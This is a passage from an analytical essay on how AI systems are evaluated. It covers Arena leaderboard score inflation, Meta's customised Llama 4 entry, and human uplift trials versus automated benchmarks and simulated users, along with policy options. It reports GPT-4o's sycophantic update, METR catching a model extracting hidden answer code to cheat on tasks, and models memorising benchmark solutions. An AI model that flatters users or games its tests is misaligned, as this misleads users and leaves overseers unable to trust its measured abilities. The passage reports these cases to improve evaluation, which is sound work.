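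The site also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from battles, while the official list of retired models had 47. Bradley-Terry ratings can compare two models that were never paired, but only if conditions stay much the same. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model removed early kept a rating based on a different mix of prompts.

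### Why the best of several scores is too high

A model's measured rating is its true rating plus some luck, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different score. Suppose a developer submits n identical copies, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. The expected value of the best score is

R + cₙσ

where R is the true rating and cₙ grows with the number of copies. In one test on the live site, the rating of a small Cohere model had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies that σ is about 11.

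| Identical copies tested | cₙ | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |

For that test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

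When versions do differ, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real, because the developer has found the version voters like most. But the developer that can run the most tests still has an advantage.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what luck alone would produce with that many votes. The inflation also shrinks as new people vote, and about half of it remains once a model has collected as many votes after its release as before.

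LMArena also replies that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was noise. This is true, but it supports the critics' argument, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

### What the operators changed

The operators make a stronger objection when they point out that the doubled win rate came from ArenaHard, where a language model does the judging, and not from votes on the site. They also say that open models received 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% they attribute to the study. That disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, and the study's own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

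The study made five recommendations, and by September 2025 the leaderboard's policy had clearly met only one of them.

| Recommendation | Policy in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers may withdraw unreleased models, and see their results privately |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number, subject to the site's capacity |
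| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Models appear more often if their rating is uncertain, but also if it is high |
| List every retired model | A public list |

If LMArena tested a model before release, it now also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck, but not the advantage of choosing among many different versions. The site also still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

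### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 that "an experimental chat version" had earned on the leaderboard. Users were trying a different model. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Maverick jumped to second place and that users were confused because the model they tried didn't seem that good.

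The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and the downloadable version ranked only 32nd. Luck in the voting is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places.

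In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one correctly. The public model was also fairly strong by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. But a buyer who chose Maverick because of the leaderboard would have been relying on a different model's score.

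### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

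Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

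The two cases have different causes. Meta customised a model to win people's preference and then advertised its leaderboard score. OpenAI blames GPT-4o's sycophancy on feedback from its own product and doesn't mention Arena votes, so the episode is not evidence that the leaderboard made models sycophantic. It shows that momentary approval can mislead a developer even with no public ranking to win. OpenAI's pre-release trials included side-by-side comparisons much like Arena's, which also failed to reveal the problem.

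### A business that ranks its customers

The leaderboard kept growing despite this. In January, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month, and raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. By October it had raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

The company earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, a service it launched in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue passed $30 million within four months and had reached $100 million by June 2026. The company says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it also ranks. There is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better position, but the company now has a financial reason to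 avoid rules its customers would dislike, such as a ban on withdrawing bad scores.

*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena has also moved beyond votes and now measures factual accuracy and how well agents carry out tasks. In October 2026, Arena added an alignment ranking, which UA.News says covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. People voting between two polished answers could easily miss all three problems.

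### Judging an answer or doing a task

A vote records which answer a person preferred, but not whether the person then did their task better. Suppose someone asks two models for help with a job application and votes for the more impressive letter. The site has no record of whether the letter contained a false claim or whether the applicant got an interview. Agreement between voters and experts doesn't show that the answers helped, because the experts were also judging answers.

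People can misjudge how much a system has helped them. The developers in Becker's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a vote among them would have favoured the AI. Training for approval can also make a model's mistakes harder to catch, as the Wen experiment found. The Decoder mentions a user who found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday work even though it ranked much lower on the leaderboard, but this is only one person's impression.

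The votes don't particularly favour assistive AI either. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 rounds, so most people voted after a single answer. A model that asks a sensible question first could easily lose to one that guesses what the person wants and gives a complete answer. A fully autonomous system could top this ranking, even though people cast all the votes.

### What a team leaderboard would inherit

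A leaderboard that scored people and AI as a team would avoid some of these problems. If the score depended on the finished work, for example on whether a program runs or a diagnosis is right, flattery would not raise it, and an assistant that praised a faulty draft would lower it. This protection would disappear if the score also included the user's satisfaction, which Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to measure, or if judges marked the work on how it looked.

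Selective publication would be a bigger problem, because trials with people are small. Suppose an AI system truly raises people's scores by 5 points out of 100, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. With 55 people in each group, luck typically moves the measured uplift by about 1.9 points. A developer that ran ten trials and published only the best could expect to report an uplift of nearly 8 points. Ten trials would need 1,100 participants, which would discourage most developers, but a company with millions of users could run them inside its own product. Evaluators could prevent this by requiring developers to register each trial in advance and publish every result.

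A team leaderboard would also need to test the version that the public can use, or it could repeat the Maverick episode. Sharing transcripts would help people learn from the best teams, but it would also be risky because the transcripts would show developers what the test involves, and a developer with more entries would see more of them.

Arena's free labour would be the hardest part to keep in a leaderboard that measured uplift. Arena's visitors come with their own questions, take a few seconds to vote, and leave once they have an answer. Measuring uplift would require some people to do the work without AI, which some developers refused to do for METR.

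## Why laboratories prefer automated tests

Uplift trials need willing participants, whereas a developer can run an automated benchmark on every new version of a model.

### What each kind of test costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports the cost of a large automated evaluation. The software ran attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. By comparison, Becker's human trial paid 16 developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks averaging two hours each, or roughly $74,000 in total.

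| | Automated evaluation | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main expense | about $40,000 | about $74,000 in pay |
| Attempts | 21,730 | 246 |
| Cost per attempt | about $2 | about $300 |
| What it compared | nine models on nine benchmarks | working with and without AI |

The pay figure leaves out the researchers' own time. But the developers were doing work their projects needed, so the money paid for that work as well as the data.

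The difference grows when a laboratory tests many versions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 runs on Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard cost about $46,000, or $190 per run. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, at several hundred dollars, and through SWE-bench Multimodal at over $2,200 for the most expensive model. At $500 a pass, testing 30 versions on SWE-bench Verified would cost $15,000. Thirty trials like Becker's would cost over $2 million in pay alone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used three months as an example of a trial's length. If each trial took that long, many of the versions would be obsolete before the results arrived.

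Outsiders can also repeat an automated test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Nobody can repeat a human trial as exactly, because the same people will have had more practice with AI six months later.

However, automated tests are getting more expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 data-science competitions, so a full pass takes 1,800 processor-hours. But even an expensive automated test has an advantage over human trials, because developers can train on tasks of the same kind.

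### Tests that double as training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program as the grader. The model attempts each problem several times. One common method compares each attempt's reward, r, with the average for the group, r̄:

A = r − r̄

Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures. If all eight pass or all eight fail, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

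Training a system on marked attempts requires a lot of marking. If a developer uses 1,000 problems, has the system attempt each one eight times, and repeats the process 100 times, there are 800,000 attempts to mark. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 30 years of full-time work.

The method used to build SWE-bench can help train models as well as test them. SWE-bench consists of issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source projects. For each issue, one set of tests fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and another checks that the rest of the program still works. A developer can create similar tasks from other projects and use them for training. An uplift trial can't be used this way because it produces a single estimate after months of work, not a score for each of the model's replies.

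Developers can also train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as rewards, but those rewards would favour approval over help. To train a model to work well with people, a laboratory would need a substitute for them that reacts as a person would and costs little more to run than a program.

### Objections to testing with people

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection about cost mainly by suggesting that laboratories share testing platforms and reserve human trials for systems close to release. Both ideas are sound, because 30 versions of a model do not need 30 trials. The two precedents they cite are less convincing. Arena gets free labour because voting takes seconds. Drug companies can hire firms to recruit trial participants quickly, but they pay for trials because regulators require them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the potential benefits justify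 the investment. That may be true for society, but a laboratory would bear the cost while many of the benefits went to others.

Another objection is that people vary in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy. Researchers have established ways of dealing with this, such as having each participant work under both conditions. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and evaluators want to detect a two-point difference between two models. With separate groups, they would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone used both models on comparable tasks, and each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.8, about 80 people would be enough.

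Such a comparison also lets everyone keep using AI. METR (2026) still considers a comparison with unaided work ideal for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, but very difficult to do accurately.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest scoring how well a model adapts to different users, which would make the variability between users part of the test. The result would be worth knowing, but measuring it would take more participants.

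Evaluators can score collaboration by counting observable results, such as the share of errors people catch, and can add validated questionnaires. The observable results are enough to answer critics who may say that good collaboration is too subjective to score, since scoring the finished work doesn't require a definition of good collaboration. Questionnaires are weaker evidence about performance, as the mistaken beliefs of the developers in Becker's study showed.

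Finally, some researchers may see this work as human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, rather than AI research. Kulveit and colleagues respond that the model may have to change. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do. This is a good reason to treat the subject as AI research, but it doesn't solve a practical problem that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab raises, which is that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments.

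### Simulated users

Many researchers compromise by using simulated users. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, one model receives a customer's goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and writes the customer's messages. The agent being tested replies, looks up records and changes them as the company's rules allow. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result.

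In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The simulated customers also wrote differently from the people.

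| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give details such as an order number at once, while a real customer might say only that she needed help with a return. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

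Simulated tests can also understate an agent's ability. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as an agent on 18 retail tasks. On tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of US participants. On tasks it had never completed with a simulator, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of the second result is probably luck, because the researchers chose those tasks after five failed runs, and a sixth might have succeeded. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A test with a single simulated customer could miss this difference.

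Changing only the simulator raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could gain nearly nine points by choosing a simulator that is easier on the agent. Neither study establishes whether simulators rank agents incorrectly, which matters more for a leaderboard. The ranking would stay the same if an easy simulated customer added 14 points to every agent's score, but it would change if one agent handled complete requests well and another was better at getting information from impatient people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

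Simulation could be even more misleading about uplift. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines language models as substitutes for participants in behavioural experiments. In the largest comparison it cites, which covers 156 studies, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated uplift trial with the same problem could show gains that real users don't get.

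Hullman and colleagues prefer to use a human sample to correct the simulation. In its simplest form, the correction is

estimate = S + (H − S′)

S is the average result from many simulated sessions, H is the average from a smaller sample of people, and S′ is the simulator's average on the same cases as those people. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of all simulated sessions. On the cases people also tried, it succeeds in 64% of sessions with people and 77% with the simulator. The corrected estimate is 78 + (64 − 77) = 65%.

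Correcting a simulator's results with a human sample is more precise than using the human sample alone only if the simulator succeeds and fails on much the same cases as people do. If the two sets of results are equally variable, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. The people in the sample must also resemble the system's users. A correction based on young Americans could be wrong for older customers in Kenya.

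A simulator that is good enough for testing may still be dangerous for training. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reviews work in which researchers use simulated users to generate training conversations, partly to make models more collaborative. If the simulated customer always supplies the order number, training does not reward the model for asking for it. The model can also ask ten needless questions without penalty if the customer never loses patience. CentaurBench, which uses a weaker model in place of the worker, has the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents could improve in the wrong direction while their simulated scores keep rising.

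### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses simulated conversations to study how AI affects the people who use it. Each of the benchmark's 809 metrics describes a behaviour and labels it beneficial or harmful. One beneficial behaviour is guiding a student's reasoning toward an independent solution. The team, led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, which works out to six per metric for each model, and used a language model to judge the results.

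The models showed beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. Models differed much more in avoiding harm (a spread of 38.6 points) than in being helpful (15.9 points). Solo benchmarks do not usually measure such behaviour, and a human trial covering 809 metrics would be extremely expensive.

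To check the judge, the researchers had experts review some of its verdicts, and a majority of the experts agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. Random agreement would probably have produced about 50%, so the judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This is reassuring about the labels, but it doesn't show that they predict what happens to users, because the test didn't measure whether any students learned. Evaluators could find out by having students work with models that scored high and low on the learning metrics, then giving them an unaided exam.

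Rankings also shifted with the benchmark, the user's age and the weighting, although the platform lets readers trace each score to its transcripts.

### The price of automation

Automated tests work badly when models find ways to pass without doing the task. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated cheating attempts.

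| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had to rely partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities to judge the model.

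A test can also give the wrong result when the model is honest. To make SWE-bench Verified, an improved version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It later audited 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

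Those flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the sound problems could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Models could exceed that limit by remembering the answers. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some original solutions or problem details from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

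That recommendation lasted until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken as well. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, some of those passes must be on broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

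OpenAI traces many of the faults to how the benchmark builders collected the tasks. The original programmers often settled the details in long discussions, which the benchmark leaves out. A model then has to guess details that it could get in a team test by asking a colleague.

These benchmarks also required a lot of human labour, though they are cheap to run. Building SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, and the two audits took at least another 2,200. Developers can spread that work over thousands of runs, so automation is still cheaper per result. But each new benchmark needs more expert work, and OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro within months.

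### Whether assistive scores would pay

So far, these failures have given laboratories a reason to use people more as examiners than as partners. OpenAI describes GDPval's approach of using privately written tasks and expert graders as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. After the second audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers. Such tests are harder to memorise and can catch mistakes that a program misses, but they still give the best score to a system that does the whole job alone.

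Some laboratories already report figures that come closer to measuring assistance. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude use that it classifies as augmentation, and its Economic Index includes the longest tasks that people complete successfully with Claude. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this task-length figure implicitly measures the person and Claude together, because users choose suitable tasks, correct the output and do some of the work themselves. OpenAI has estimated how much time a model saves when an expert reviews its work, and has reported how often people intervene in its agents' longer tasks. These figures are useful, but none measures how much better people worked with the current product than with the previous one.

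Cost alone doesn't explain why laboratories publish so little about uplift. Seven of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees examined whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. Developers use such evidence in safety decisions, so they evidently find trials worth paying for when a release may depend on the result. One interviewee complained that the documents developers publish with their models often leave out basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

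Buyers could create a similar incentive to measure uplift in ordinary work, especially companies whose staff can't keep up with reviewing AI-written code. But there is little public evidence that buyers demand uplift figures, and a vendor's average may not apply to their own employees. A large buyer might learn more by randomly assigning each employee one of two products.

Laboratories could run such comparisons more cheaply than anyone else. Paskov and colleagues report that one expert suggested researchers use phased product releases, since companies often can't give a new system to everyone at once. If a laboratory chose the first users at random, it could compare their work with that of people still using the old model. It would need users' consent to measure their finished work, and a way to measure it. It would also have little commercial reason to publish the result if the new model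 helped people no more than the old one.

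## What funders and governments could do

Funders and governments could pay for uplift trials, or make prizes, contracts and legal approval depend on the results. They already use most of these tools for AI, but rarely to measure how much better people work with it.

### Pro-worker AI

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), makes the fullest policy case for assistive AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what people can do. They describe five kinds of technology, only one of which is clearly pro-worker.

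| Kind of technology | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Depends |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Depends |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cable | No |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics require new skills from electricians | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do more | A blood oximeter | Depends |

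An uplift trial can't distinguish between these kinds. Suppose a tool lets each electrician install 50% more cable a day, and the price of an installation then falls by 40%. A day's work would sell for 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what it did before, so earnings would fall despite the large uplift.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine two systems for aircraft technicians. One directs every step, so the technicians do little more than observe and follow instructions. The other helps them diagnose harder faults and learn faster. A novice would do much better with either system than without it, but airlines using the first would no longer need to pay for expertise. Testing technicians without help after several months would distinguish the two systems better than measuring uplift does.

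The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and isn't sure anyone does. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from a free-market think tank, adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no federal plan can steer neatly. One of the economists' own examples supports both objections. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and think the difference lies in the intention behind it, so an evaluator who tested only the software might give both the same score.

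They propose nine policies. Four concern what governments buy, fund and know:

- using public spending on health care and education to shape AI there
- hiring AI experts
- funding research on how people and AI work together
- running competitions

The other five proposals would tax labour and equipment equally, strengthen competition policy, give workers a say, protect people whose expertise trains AI, and loosen licensing so that nurses, for example, could do more with AI tools. None of the nine proposals is a metric, but a government that pays for pro-worker AI needs a way to recognise it.

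### Grants for shared trials

Some foundations already fund related work. Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic funders, supported the Princeton reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, as did several Princeton programmes, and OpenAI and Google gave it computing credits. But the study tested agents without human partners. The Hewlett, Smith Richardson and Stone foundations supported the pro-worker paper, which makes a policy argument and does not report a trial. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme whose priorities include labour and the economy.

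Funders could also pay for resources that many trials could share, such as a library of tasks, a pool of participants and copies of models that developers agree not to change. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who run uplift trials, and argue in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that public and philanthropic funders are best placed to support this because no single organisation has a strong reason to. The same is true of trials that compare several companies' models.

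Sharing would also save money. Suppose five teams each test one model, with 400 people using it and 400 working without AI. Together they need 4,000 people. One trial of all five models would need 2,400, because the models can share one group working without AI. Its results would also be easier to compare because everyone faces the same tasks.

The teams would first have to agree on what they were measuring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways. RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute has used it for studies of how AI might help people do harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. A law that required developers to "report uplift" could therefore produce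 figures that nobody could compare.

Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines that a funder could attach to a grant. Among other things, researchers should keep the model version fixed, monitor whether the control group secretly uses AI, and have an independent party confirm that their code produces the published results. The guidelines also set a stricter statistical threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05. In the earlier example of comparing two models with separate groups to detect a two-point difference, the stricter threshold would raise the number of participants from about 800 to about 1,330, and the funder would have to pay for the larger study.

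With a shared task library, researchers may choose tasks that are easy to score rather than ones that matter, and developers could train on any tasks they see. Funders could reserve some tasks for a single use and withhold the last payment until a team publishes its results, whether or not they are favorable.

### Prizes and what DARPA's rewarded

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend competitions like those run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. DARPA's driverless-car races are good evidence that a prize metric can direct a field. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish a desert course of about 140 miles with nobody aboard or steering remotely. No vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six finished a course through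 mock city streets with traffic. Leading members of the winning teams later built self-driving cars at Google, in the project that became Waymo.

DARPA's prize for its driverless vehicle races gave no credit for helping a driver, so a system that let a tired soldier drive the route safely would not have qualified. DARPA intended this, because Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The military missed that goal, and later progress in driverless vehicles also came from better sensors and computers, but the races gave researchers a common target and a deadline.

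A prize could reward AI systems for how well they assist people. Organisers might, for example, give each entrant's system to a random group of nurses whom the entrant had not chosen or trained, score the nurses' decisions on unseen cases, and test them again later without the system. They would also run the best available AI alone on the same cases, so that copying its answers would not be enough to win.

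Such a contest is harder to judge than a race because individual results vary widely. Suppose 100 people use each finalist's system, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one system is truly better by one point, the worse one still wins about a quarter of the time. Organisers could use larger groups in the final, or split the money among all entrants that meet a set standard. A prize can also draw companies into a field, but it gives them less reason to stay after it ends.

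### Commitments to buy

A purchase commitment promises a market to whoever meets a specification. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries, provided the vaccines met published requirements. Manufacturers supplied them, but the vaccines were already far along in development, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can redirect research.

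A hospital group could make a similar promise for AI. Suppose it has 10,000 nurses who each work 200 shifts a year, and their time costs $50 an hour. A system that saved each nurse 20 minutes per shift without increasing errors would free up nursing time worth about $33 million a year. The group could commit half that sum to any product that achieved this in an independent trial, and it would pay nothing if no product succeeded.

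The hospitals might still use the product to employ fewer people, since with an uplift of 25%, 80 nurses can do the work of 100. A commitment tied only to uplift could then pay for job cuts. A buyer with other aims would have to put them in the contract, for example by requiring nurses to spend the saved time with patients. A vendor could also save time in the trial by leaving problems for another department to fix, and the buyer would notice this only by following cases to the end.

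### Ordinary procurement

Governments can influence what they already buy without a new fund. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that public insurance pays for 43% of US health care, or $2.1 trillion in 2023, and that public money covers 92% of spending on schools. They also cite a 2009 law that introduced payments and penalties for hospitals, after which the share with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. So payment rules can spread a technology quickly, though the staff who use it don't necessarily benefit.

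The US Patent and Trademark Office could test whether changes to its AI search tools help examiners work better. By June 2024, almost 80% of its examiners had used an AI search tool, but that figure doesn't measure how well they examine patents. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call one such tool pro-worker because it may free examiners for deeper analysis. The office could randomly assign applications to examiners with either the old version of the tool or a new one, compare the time taken, and have senior examiners check a sample for missed documents.

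Current US rules, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to ensure human oversight, but not to compare how staff perform with and without the system. In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a draft method that agencies could use for such a comparison. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes four stages for designing a test around an organisation's own goals, and NIST invited procurement specialists to comment on it. Because the method is customisable, buyers could choose whether to measure uplift and checking time, and vendors will prefer tests that leave both out.

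### Public tests with people

NIST has also tested AI with ordinary users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. Each test had up to three levels: fixed prompts, people trying to make the system break its rules, and field tests in which people used it as they might at home.

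NIST (2025) combined experts' labels and users' questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. In the published examples, tests with people gave different results from tests with fixed prompts.

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

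NIST warns against comparing different applications, but readers can compare the scores within each row. The television guide scored worse when ordinary people used it, and the meal planner scored better. If the field scores are right, a test without people would have given misleading results for both.

The field tests still don't measure uplift, because the instructions include no group that planned a meal or trip without AI. Users rated whether the information was accurate and whether they had finished quickly, but impressions of speed can be wrong, as they were in Becker's trial. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions effects on workers only as something the programme might examine later. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA does not certify products, so a developer loses nothing by not taking part. The programme continues, with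 a planning manual for ARIA-style tests listed by NIST and dated September 2026, and adding a control group would be a modest change.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models with developers' cooperation, mainly for security risks such as cyberattacks.

Britain has gone further towards measuring how much AI helps people with ordinary work. *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran as part of the early work of the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. Researchers chose four activities common across occupations and randomly gave some of the 500 participants a leading language model from early 2025. On average, people with AI scored 25% higher than those without it, with no clear difference in how long they took.

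| Activity | Quality with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | 23% higher | No clear change |
| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | 42% less |

The sample is small for four tasks, and AISI calls the results preliminary. AI systems graded the answers, though their grades mostly agreed well with human grades. One of the measures, points per minute, would be a risky target. A score of 10 in five minutes counts the same as 20 in ten, so a half-finished answer can tie with a complete one.

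AISI plans to run AI agents on the same tasks next, with minimal human input. It would then have scores for people alone, people with AI, and AI nearly alone. If the models were comparable, that would be almost everything needed to calculate synergy. However, AISI wants to use the new results to identify which tasks and occupations are exposed to automation. Employers could use the same figures to decide where to keep or replace people.

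### What car safety ratings achieved

Public scores can change products even when no minimum score is required. Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments and motoring groups, published its first crash ratings in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for occupant protection, but a Volvo did so within months. Buyers could understand the stars, and manufacturers could advertise them.

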